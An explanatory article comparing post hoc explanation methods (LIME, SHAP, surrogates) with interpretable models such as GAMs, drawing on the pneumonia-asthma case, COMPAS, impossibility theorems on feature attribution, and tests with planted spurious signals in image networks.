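# Explaining a black box afterwards or building a model that can be read: fidelity, accuracy and the ability to correct errors

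## What is the choice between explaining a model afterwards and building one that can be read?

A machine-learning model uses numbers fitted to past cases during training to compute an output, such as a patient's risk of dying, from an input, such as the patient's age and test results. The most accurate models often contain so many of these numbers that nobody can follow how the input leads to the output. Someone who needs to know why a model gives its answers can train such a model anyway and then use a second method to explain its answers, or train a different kind of model that is simple enough for people to read directly. A medical research team faced this choice in an early case.

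### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. A model would estimate each patient's probability of death, and doctors would admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The researchers planned to follow this work with a clinical trial. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts how the team chose its model; Rich Caruana had worked on the original project. Neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights, predicted best. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that takes a weighted sum of the patient's features. AUC is the chance that a model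 scores a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The team nevertheless decided not to use the networks on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

Another method in the comparison, a program that searches the data for if-then rules, revealed the problem. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give a typical rule: if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk. On one of the pneumonia datasets, the program also learned that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. No doctor would believe that, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they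 died less often than other pneumonia patients. If doctors used a model with this pattern to decide admissions, it would recommend sending home patients whose survival had depended on intensive care.

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) had explicitly stated that, because their records covered only hospital inpatients, they had to assume that patients very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. That assumption fails for patients with asthma. Assigning patients to home or hospital at random would have given better data, but they judged such a trial unethical. The asthma error therefore came from a mismatch between the data and the intended use, and any accurate learning method would have learned it. In a later talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*,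 Caruana (2017) said that the same model would be good for a health insurer but would need repair before a hospital used it for admissions.

The asthma pattern was not quite the reason the team gave for rejecting the networks. Nobody had seen the pattern in a network, but the team inferred that the networks had learned it because the rule learner had. They also knew several ways to remove it: retrain without the asthmatics, drop asthma from the inputs, or relabel the asthmatics in the training data as deaths (which confuses the care they received with the outcome). Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, which could be corrected by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

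The team could not find out what else the networks had learned. Caruana and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Checking the rule learner would not have been enough to find such problems, because the networks were more accurate and could have learned patterns that it had missed. Two decades later, an interpretable model that the same group trained on the larger pneumonia dataset did reveal further suspect patterns of this kind.

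The decision probably sacrificed less accuracy than 0.86 against 0.77 suggests. Those figures match the results of Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, who trained 11 models on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686 others. The predicted outcome included severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death. Their best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. But logistic regression had scored 0.828 with only 1,200 training cases, and Cooper and colleagues suspected that its variable-selection procedure had caused the drop. The readable rule learner scored 0.851, which was not significantly different statistically from the network's score. In Cooper and colleagues' 1997 comparison on the larger dataset of 14,199 inpatients, the error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage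 point of each other.

### Black boxes, explanations and surrogates

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calls a model a *black box* if it is too complicated for any human to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. The best pneumonia network of 2005 was too complicated because it averaged the predictions of ten networks with 15,104 weights each. An example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again.

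A *post hoc explanation* is an account of an already trained model, produced by a separate method. One example is a saliency map, an overlay that marks the regions of an image with the most influence on the model's output. An *interpretable model* is one whose form lets people read how it computes its outputs. Rudin gives the example of a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and no arrest for everyone else. These rules are the entire model, so a defendant could check its prediction by hand. Some researchers prefer the word "glassbox" for such models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) uses this term and describes the explanations these models provide as "lossless".

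Explanations can also be *local*, concerning a single output, or *global*, concerning the model as a whole. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) uses SHAP as an example of a local explanation. SHAP is a popular method that divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the input features. If a model puts a patient's risk at 25% and the average prediction is 11%, SHAP attributes part of the 14-point difference to age, part to blood pressure, and so on. The paper's global example is the partial dependence plot, a curve that shows how the model's output varies with one feature across the whole dataset.

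Many post hoc methods build a *surrogate*, a simple model that imitates the black box. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes training the simple model on the original features, using the black box's predictions in place of the real outcomes. A small decision tree that imitates a pneumonia network over all patients would be a global surrogate. A weighted sum that imitates the network only for patients very similar to Mrs Smith would be a local surrogate, and would explain only her prediction.

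A surrogate's *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match those of the black box. If the decision tree and the network agree on 90 patients out of 100, the tree's fidelity is 90%. *Faithfulness* is whether the explanation describes the computation that the black box performs. A surrogate can have high fidelity without being faithful, as Rudin shows with models that predict re-arrest. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Because age and criminal history correlate with race in the American data, a surrogate that includes race could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule like "this person will be arrested because they are black", even though the original model does not use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica mistook a surrogate's rule for the model's own when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself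 depended on race. Because COMPAS is secret, outsiders cannot read the model to check whether it does.

Researchers use the term "fidelity" loosely. Hatherley and colleagues, for instance, quote a definition under which a "high-fidelity" explanation must emulate the way the model arrived at its result, which is a requirement for faithfulness.

### Additive models

A rule list with three rules is easy to read but too crude for many problems. The generalized additive model, or GAM, which the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed in the late 1980s, has more room to fit the data and keeps the effect of each feature separate. Caruana and colleagues write it as

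$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, say the patient's age. The *shape function* $f_j$ is a curve that gives the feature's contribution at each value. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so the constant $\beta_0$ is the baseline, and a contribution above zero means more risk than average. $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, which for a yes-or-no outcome such as death is its probability, $p$. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A straight line forces risk to climb at the same rate from age 20 to 90, whereas a GAM can learn that risk stays flat until 50 and climbs steeply after that. For a feature like asthma, the curve has only two points, and the fault of the 1990s would show up as a lower value for "yes" than for "no".

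The remaining symbol, $g$, is the *link function*. A sum of contributions can come to any number at all, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1, and $g$ translates between the two scales. For yes-or-no outcomes it is the *log odds*:

$$g(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ is the total score. Suppose the baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 10%. If a very high fever contributes +1, the score becomes −1.2 and the probability about 23%. If abnormal blood pressure contributes another +1, the score is −0.2 and the probability about 45%. Each point multiplies the odds by the same factor, roughly 2.7, but the first point added 13 percentage points of risk and the second added 22. Anyone who reads the curves of a GAM has to keep this in mind, because the heights on the page are not probabilities.

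Separate curves cannot express everything. Caruana uses parity as the extreme case: the output is 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and 0 when both or neither are. Neither switch on its own carries any information about the answer, so no sum of one curve per switch will produce it. A GA2M adds functions of selected pairs of features:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

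People can still read a pair function if it is drawn as a coloured map with one feature along each side. With three switches, however, pair functions can't represent parity either, and a model that can combine all its features freely is a black box again.

The additive form also does not guarantee that anyone will read the whole model. Caruana and colleagues trained another GA2M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It has more than 4,000 terms, and they presented it by showing the six terms that contributed most to the risk of each of three patients. These contributions are exact, which a surrogate's explanations are not guaranteed to be, but a reader who sees six terms out of 4,000 has not inspected the model for unknown faults in the way the pneumonia team wanted.

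### Predicting a model's response and changing it

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, call a model intelligible to the degree that a user can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. Earlier writers had suggested that a model is interpretable if a person can work out its output for a given input. Predicting the effect of a change is easier. Weld and Bansal give the example of a model that judges whether a passage of text is positive or negative by adding up weights for thousands of words. Nobody could do the sum in their head, but the weight of a single word shows how the result would change if the writer left that word out.

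The second half concerns control. Logistic regression passed it in the pneumonia study because changing the asthma weight changes the model. A surrogate may help a user with prediction, but redrawing its curve for asthma changes only the surrogate, and the network will continue to score asthmatics as before. Weld and Bansal still see a use for explanation. They see a tension between concise and accurate explanations, and propose interactive software that lets users keep asking for detail until they are satisfied.

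The choice for any particular use depends on the accuracy of the model's predictions, the fidelity of people's account of the model, and their ability to correct its faults. Rudin holds that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, because an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere and because the black box seldom predicts better when the data consist of meaningful features. Defenders of post hoc methods hold that an approximate explanation can be good enough for its purpose. Hatherley and colleagues argue that it can help doctors judge when to overrule a model, and Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that it can suggest scientific hypotheses for experiments to test.

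The two sides partly have different uses in mind. Rudin accepts black boxes as a tool for exploring data, and Oh defends post hoc explanations only for models that researchers can freely examine, and only when the explanations are checked empirically. They disagree about how much an approximation is worth to a person who must act on a single prediction. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) restates the critics' case strongly, arguing that post hoc explanations approximate a system's outputs but do not explain how it reasons. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes a milder position on language models, arguing that post hoc methods can succeed but ordinary training does not guarantee that they will.

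## How closely can an after-the-fact explanation match the model?

An approximate explanation is useful if it closely matches the model, or if readers can tell where the two differ. For models that predict from tables of features, most of the popular post hoc methods produce additive explanations, which represent an output as a sum of contributions from separate features. An additive global surrogate uses one sum for the whole model. LIME and SHAP, two of the most popular local methods, produce a new sum for each prediction.

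### Copying the whole model

Researchers call the training of a global surrogate on a black box's outputs *distillation*. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, distilled neural networks into GAMs by choosing the curves that minimise the average squared difference from the network's output:

$$\min_{h_0,\dots,h_p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(F(x^{j})-h_0-\sum_{i=1}^{p}h_i(x^{j}_i)\Big)^2$$

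Here $F$ is the network, $x^j$ is one of the $n$ inputs, and $h_i$ is the surrogate's curve for feature $i$. The real outcomes do not appear in the formula, so the surrogate should copy the network's mistakes too. Tan and colleagues checked this on artificial data generated from a known additive function. The typical error was 0.02 for a GAM trained directly on the data, 0.14 for the network, and 0.12 for the network's surrogate. Since a GAM could match the function almost perfectly, the surrogate's errors must have come from the network.

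That formula was additive, which suited the surrogate. Suppose instead that a black box computes a risk score $f = 4x_1x_2$ from two yes-or-no features, say fever ($x_1$) and low blood pressure ($x_2$), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A patient with both gets a score of 4 and everyone else gets 0. Half the patients have a fever, half have low blood pressure, and the two are independent, so all four combinations are equally common. Patients with a fever average 2 points and patients without one average 0, and the same goes for low blood pressure. The best additive surrogate is

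$$g = -1 + 2x_1 + 2x_2$$

| Fever | Low blood pressure | Black box | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| no | yes | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| yes | yes | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The surrogate is off by 1 for every patient, yet it explains two thirds of the variance in the black box's scores, because the variance is 3 and the surrogate's average squared error is 1. Someone who read the surrogate would conclude that curing a fever lowers the black box's score by 2. It actually lowers the score by 4 for patients who also have low blood pressure and by nothing for the rest.

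Adding a function of the pair, $(2x_1-1)(2x_2-1)$, makes the surrogate exact. But even an exact formula does not necessarily determine what each feature contributes, because the same black box can be written either as two separate contributions plus a pair function or as the single product $4x_1x_2$, in which neither feature contributes anything by itself.

The size of this problem varies widely between real datasets. When Tan and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals, their network had a typical error of 0.38, its additive surrogate 0.98, and a surrogate with pair functions 0.60. The hour of the day probably affects rentals differently on working days and holidays, which separate curves for hour and type of day cannot express. On the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, the network and its additive surrogate both had an AUC of 0.82. These figures compare predictions with real outcomes,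 so they are only indirect evidence of fidelity. A surrogate cannot be a close copy of the network if it predicts much worse, but one that predicts equally well might still give different predictions for individual patients.

### Fitting a surrogate around one prediction

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, gives up on the whole model and imitates it only near the input that needs explaining. It first describes the input as a list of components that people can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of a photograph. It then makes thousands of variants by removing components at random, runs the black box on each variant, and gives more weight to variants that resemble the original. Finally it fits a short weighted sum to the black box's outputs. In symbols, the explanation of input $x$ is

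$$\xi(x)=\underset{g\in G}{\arg\min}\ \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $G$ is a family of simple models, $z$ is a variant, and $z'$ lists the components it still contains. The misfit $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the squared differences between the black box $f$ and the surrogate $g$. The weight $\pi_x$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the explanation simple. Ribeiro and colleagues strictly limited the number of components, so the explanation of an email might consist of ten words and their weights.

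A local explanation depends on how wide a neighbourhood it is fitted to. Suppose we fit a weighted sum around the patient with both fever and low blood pressure, giving this patient a weight of 1, patients who differ in one feature 1/4, and patients who differ in both 1/16. Without a complexity penalty, the best fit is $-2.56 + 3.2x_1 + 3.2x_2$. It predicts 3.84 for our patient, close to the true 4, but is off by 2.56 for a patient with neither symptom. A narrower neighbourhood pushes both coefficients towards 4, which is how much the black box's output actually changes if one of this patient's symptoms is cured. Weighting all patients equally gives coefficients of 2, as in the global surrogate. The black box does not determine the right width, so the user has to choose it.

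Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that in some cases no choice would work. If a classifier labels photographs as retro because they are sepia-toned, removing patches will not reveal that, because the colour is everywhere. If the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful weighted sum. They proposed measuring how well the surrogate fits the variants and showing the result to the user.

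Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define this kind of fit as *neighbourhood fidelity*, the average squared difference between surrogate and black box over inputs near $x$. They trained networks with an extra penalty on this difference. This reduced the explanations' error by at least about 25%, often by more than half, and the networks predicted as accurately as before or slightly better. The method is a compromise between the two approaches because it changes the black box to make it easier to explain, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

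Fidelity figures from different papers may not be comparable. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas that researchers use and found that what one paper calls "robustness" another may call "stability" or even "fidelity". Different explanations can also fit about equally well. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of 120 cases under different ways of grouping numerical values into bands. LIME's fit score stayed almost constant even when its attributions differed, so a user could not tell from the score which attributions to believe.

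### Dividing one prediction among its features

SHAP starts from the model's average output and reveals the features of the input one at a time, recording how the expected output changes at each step. The result depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the idea from the economist Lloyd Shapley's method for dividing the earnings of a team among its members. The attribution of feature $i$ is

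$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all $M$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

For the patient with both symptoms, the average score is 1. Learning about the fever raises the expected score to 2, and then learning about the blood pressure raises it to 4. The fever adds 1 point if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 1.5. Blood pressure also adds an average of 1.5, and $1 + 1.5 + 1.5$ is exactly 4.

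SHAP also reproduces the output for each of the other patients, because it computes a separate sum for each one. The additive surrogate was wrong for all of them. Tan and colleagues saw the same effect in the bicycle data. Individual SHAP explanations, used as predictions, had an error of 0.37, about the same as the network's. When they averaged the explanations into one curve per feature, the error rose to 1.02.

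The contributions SHAP assigns to each feature can account exactly for the model's score and still be misread. For a patient with a fever and normal blood pressure, SHAP assigns +0.5 to the fever and −1.5 to the blood pressure, which together bring the average score of 1 down to the correct score of 0. Curing the fever would not lower this patient's score, although the +0.5 may suggest that it would.

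Lundberg and Lee defend SHAP as the only additive method with three properties. The attributions must add up to the output, an absent feature must get nothing, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) works through the proof that only the Shapley values have these properties. The properties are reasonable rules for dividing a total, but none requires an attribution to predict how the output changes when the feature does.

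Exact SHAP values also take a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each new feature and exceeds a million with 20 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore estimate the values by fitting a weighted sum, as LIME does, with the subsets weighted so that the fit gives Shapley's answer. The usual shortcut for estimating $v(S)$ treats the features as independent, which they rarely are.

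### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that every explanation of a black box is wrong somewhere, because if one matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90% of inputs gives a wrong explanation for the other 10%, and people who do not know whether their case is in that 10% cannot trust the explanation. Rudin thinks they cannot trust the black box either.

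The first step is convincing for global surrogates. If a GAM imitates the pneumonia network and predicts deaths equally well, a hospital has little reason to keep the network. The step is less convincing for local explanations. Many neural networks are *piecewise linear*, which means that the possible inputs fall into regions and the network computes a weighted sum within each one. That sum explains the network perfectly inside its region but cannot replace it, because different sums apply in other regions. However, a region may be too small to contain any change that a user cares about.

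The 90% example is too pessimistic about finding mismatches, since anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a particular case. But agreement on the other 90% does not make those explanations right, because a surrogate can reach the same output from different features. In Rudin's example, a rule about race imitates a model based on age and criminal history. The agreement rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of correct explanations, and the true share could be much lower.

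An explanation can also be true but leave out too much. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog whose saliency maps look almost the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

Rudin's remedy, an interpretable model, avoids these problems only if people can read all of it. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, warn that many supposedly interpretable networks have only one readable part. For example, some language networks use *attention*, a weighted sum whose weights anyone can inspect. Researchers took these weights to show which words mattered. In older designs, however, an earlier, unreadable part of the network has already mixed the words together, so each weight applies to a mixture rather than a single word.

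### COMPAS and ProPublica

In ProPublica's linear model of the COMPAS scores, race had a positive weight. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so race could have this weight in the linear model even if COMPAS did not use race.

Suppose the COMPAS score climbs steeply among the youngest defendants, and black defendants are more often very young. A straight line for age cannot follow the steep part, so it sets the scores of the youngest too low. A linear model that includes race will fit better if it gives race some positive weight, because race helps identify the people whose scores the line underestimates. This would happen even if race had never been an input to COMPAS.

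Besides using the linear model, ProPublica's reporters compared the scores with whether defendants reoffended within two years. Among those who did not, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high risk score. This comparison uses only the scores and the outcomes, so it holds whatever formula COMPAS uses. Even the linear model supports a claim about outputs, that black defendants tended to get higher scores than white defendants after a rough adjustment for age and record. Such a disparity may be unjust whether or not race is an input.

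Rudin is still right that the linear model could not show how COMPAS computes its scores. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. ProPublica's model is much easier to defend as a summary of predictions than as an explanation.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

People often want to learn from an explanation what would happen if something changed. A rejected loan applicant asks whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist asks whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some of the most popular attribution methods cannot guarantee better answers to such questions than random guessing.

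The theorem covers methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over some reference data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the real one.

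Even when a model has only one feature, that feature's attribution may not show how the model responds to small changes in it. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and it gives an applicant a 60% chance of approval when the average is 50%. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference, so income's attribution must be +10 points. The attribution is the same whether the chance of approval rises, falls or stays flat around the applicant's income. Changing the model's predictions at distant incomes changes the average, and can therefore produce any attribution without altering how the model behaves near the applicant.

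The general theorem has two main conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the input, and some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Now suppose a user wants to decide from the attribution whether the model's output rises or falls with the feature. Let the *specificity* be the chance of correctly accepting that it rises, and the *sensitivity* the chance of correctly detecting that it falls, each for the least favourable model in the class. Then every possible test obeys

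$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip that ignores the attribution achieves equality. The same holds for any other pair of behaviours the user wants to tell apart, such as responding or not responding to the watermark.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee but does not show how often SHAP misleads in practice. If the user knows that the model is linear, for instance, the problem disappears. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found that, for one simple family of curves with a single feature, the attribution had the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the models.

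They then tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and checked whether the attributions had predicted how the output changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and the plain *gradient* (the slope of the output at the input) did much better on some of the tabular tasks, though not reliably. Every method did about as well as guessing on the image datasets.

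Their alternative is to run the model itself on many altered inputs. Suppose we want to know whether a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs will detect such a response more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. The method requires only the ability to run the model, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

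A single number from a GAM has the same limitation. When SHAP explains a GAM on the scale where contributions add, its attribution for a feature is the height of that feature's shape function at the feature's value. A reader can't tell from that height alone whether the curve is rising, but the GAM also shows the rest of the curve.

### Disagreement between methods

For the patient with both symptoms, the global surrogate gives the fever 2 points, the LIME-style fit gives it 3.2, and SHAP gives it 1.5, while curing the fever would lower the score by 4. Each number is calculated correctly, but they measure different things, and a user who does not know this will think that the methods contradict each other.

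Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared whether the methods agreed on the most important features, the order of those features, and the direction of each one's effect on the prediction. They did not mind differences in the raw numbers, because they knew the scales were not comparable. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

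Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six explanation methods. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the eleven most important words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

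Disagreement was usually at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, and it was stronger for data with more features. When the researchers showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, the participants did not choose in a consistent way. In 86% of responses about how they settle such conflicts, people either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

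*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the black box so that different explanation methods agree about it. This would make the explanations somewhat less confusing for users, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, since two methods can share the same mistake. Users also cannot assume good faith, because a developer can build a biased model whose explanations look harmless.

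Even a single method can give unstable results. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) compared three methods on the same neural network, using a robustness score on which anything under 50 counts as highly unstable. On the standard Adult dataset, LIME averaged 18 and SHAP 14, while DeepLIFT, which uses the network's internal structure, averaged 85. LIME also varies from run to run because it samples its variants at random. In the 2026 tests of grouped features, grouping values into five or more bands changed LIME's attributions no more than this random variation did. With three bands, SHAP's attributions typically shifted by about 5% of their total, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking, but the top three features never changed places.

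### Which guarantees are possible

Part of the instability comes from the data. When two features carry nearly the same information, a model can use either one. Tan and colleagues showed this by doubling the recorded bicycle rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18, leaving the "feels like" temperature unchanged, and retraining their network. The surrogate's curve for temperature had the expected bump, but so did its curve for the "feels like" temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with the actual temperature.

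*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this difficulty as a theorem, with a computer-checked proof in the proof language Lean. If features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking covers all the features, not that attributions add up. The three properties conflict because equally accurate models can rely on the features in opposite orders. Suppose one trained network relies more on temperature and a retrained copy relies more on the "feels like" temperature. A ranking that is faithful to both networks has to change between them, so a ranking that stays the same is wrong about at least one. The remaining option is to leave the two features unranked, as a tie.

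Under this theorem, it is still possible to describe one particular network accurately. The theorem matters when people treat the ranking as a fact about bicycle rentals, or expect it to stay the same after the next round of training.

Finding an explanation that is guaranteed to match the model can also take too much computation. Oh cites proofs by Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) and by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) that many such tasks are NP-hard or worse, including explaining single predictions, explaining whole models, and finding a small circuit inside a network that accounts for its behaviour. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Oh concludes that strong guarantees of fidelity are infeasible except in very restricted cases.

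Results of this kind concern exact answers in the hardest cases. An approximation that is quick to compute may still be good for a particular model, and users can test it on as many inputs as they like. But they generally cannot get an efficient procedure that works for any model and returns a short explanation with proof that it is right. Simple models are an exception. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, a feature's exact SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, which takes one multiplication.

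### Approximation in science

Oh accepts that post hoc explanations are approximations but denies that this makes them worthless. Scientists often learn from models they know to be partly false, because they know roughly where the simplifications are and test the predictions. Under the corresponding standard for explanations, which Oh calls *bounded factivity*, an explanation can provide knowledge if its users state its limits and test its implications against evidence.

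Oh also replies to Rudin that an interpretable model is itself a simplification of the world. If people accept such a model because it is understandable and reasonably close to reality, Oh argues, they should be willing to accept an explanation that is understandable and reasonably close to the black box.

The comparison is only partly fair. A three-line rule list may be a crude account of why people reoffend, but it is an exact account of how it makes its own predictions. Any model differs from the world it describes, and a post hoc explanation also differs from the model. Whether this second difference matters depends on what the user wants to know.

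Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Klein and colleagues (2024). They trained networks to recognise the disease in images of pancreatic tissue and used several post hoc methods to see which structures the networks relied on. Diabetes researchers usually concentrate on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on other cell types and on nerve tissue. The explanations also highlighted fat cells close to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

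This is a good use of a post hoc explanation, and would be even if the explanation had misdescribed the network, because the evidence for the finding is the measurements in the tissue. The explanation was used only to choose where to measure. Oh therefore limits the defence to models that make predictions for scientific research, not generative models such as chatbots. Oh also admits that the defence relies mainly on this one case and does not say how close an approximation has to be.

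A defendant who wants to know why a model rated him high-risk is asking about the model itself, so no measurement of the outside world can make up for a wrong explanation. If he can run the model, he can at least change one answer at a time and see whether the score changes, but he can't do this if the model is secret.

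## Can explanations reveal a fault nobody suspected?

The pneumonia team learned about the asthma pattern because a rule learner had printed it. Someone who has only a black box and a post hoc explanation must use the explanation to spot the model's fault, without knowing what to look for. Researchers test whether this is possible by planting a fault in a model and asking someone else to find it.

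Image networks often rely on a *spurious signal*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In the best-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow in the background. The explanation exposed a fault that accuracy on similar photographs would have missed, because snow predicts wolves in those photographs too. Anyone who sees that the network relies on snow understands at once what is wrong.

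Snow was also an easy case because it is visible, occupies distinct parts of the photograph, and is a natural thing to suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) point out in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that in many such successes the researchers already knew or suspected the signal. They also mention a network that detected hip fractures partly from the type of scanner, which may leave no mark that a heatmap can highlight.

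### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photographs

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and recognising ten breeds of dog. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a background blur to the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so a network could recognise this class from the tag alone.

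To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they calculated a *spurious score*:

$$\text{score}=P\big(f(x\text{ with signal})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer for image $x$, and $j$ is the class that had the signal in training. If the network assigns 100 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and adding the tag changes its answer to "before puberty" for 90 of them, the score is 0.9. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

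They tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps, produced by four attribution methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which traces the output back through the network but keeps only positive influences. The second was TCAV, a concept method that measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept the user chooses and illustrates with example images. The third was influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each affects the network's error on a particular image.

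Three measures compare the explanations:

- *Known signal*: does the explanation of a spurious network, on an image with the signal, highlight only the signal? A high score is good.
- *Cause for concern*: on images without the signal, how similar are the explanations of a spurious network and a normal one? A high score is bad, because a user who sees only clean images will notice nothing unusual.
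- *False alarm*: on images with the signal, how similar are the explanations of a normal network and a spurious one? A high score is bad, because the user may accuse a network that ignores the signal.

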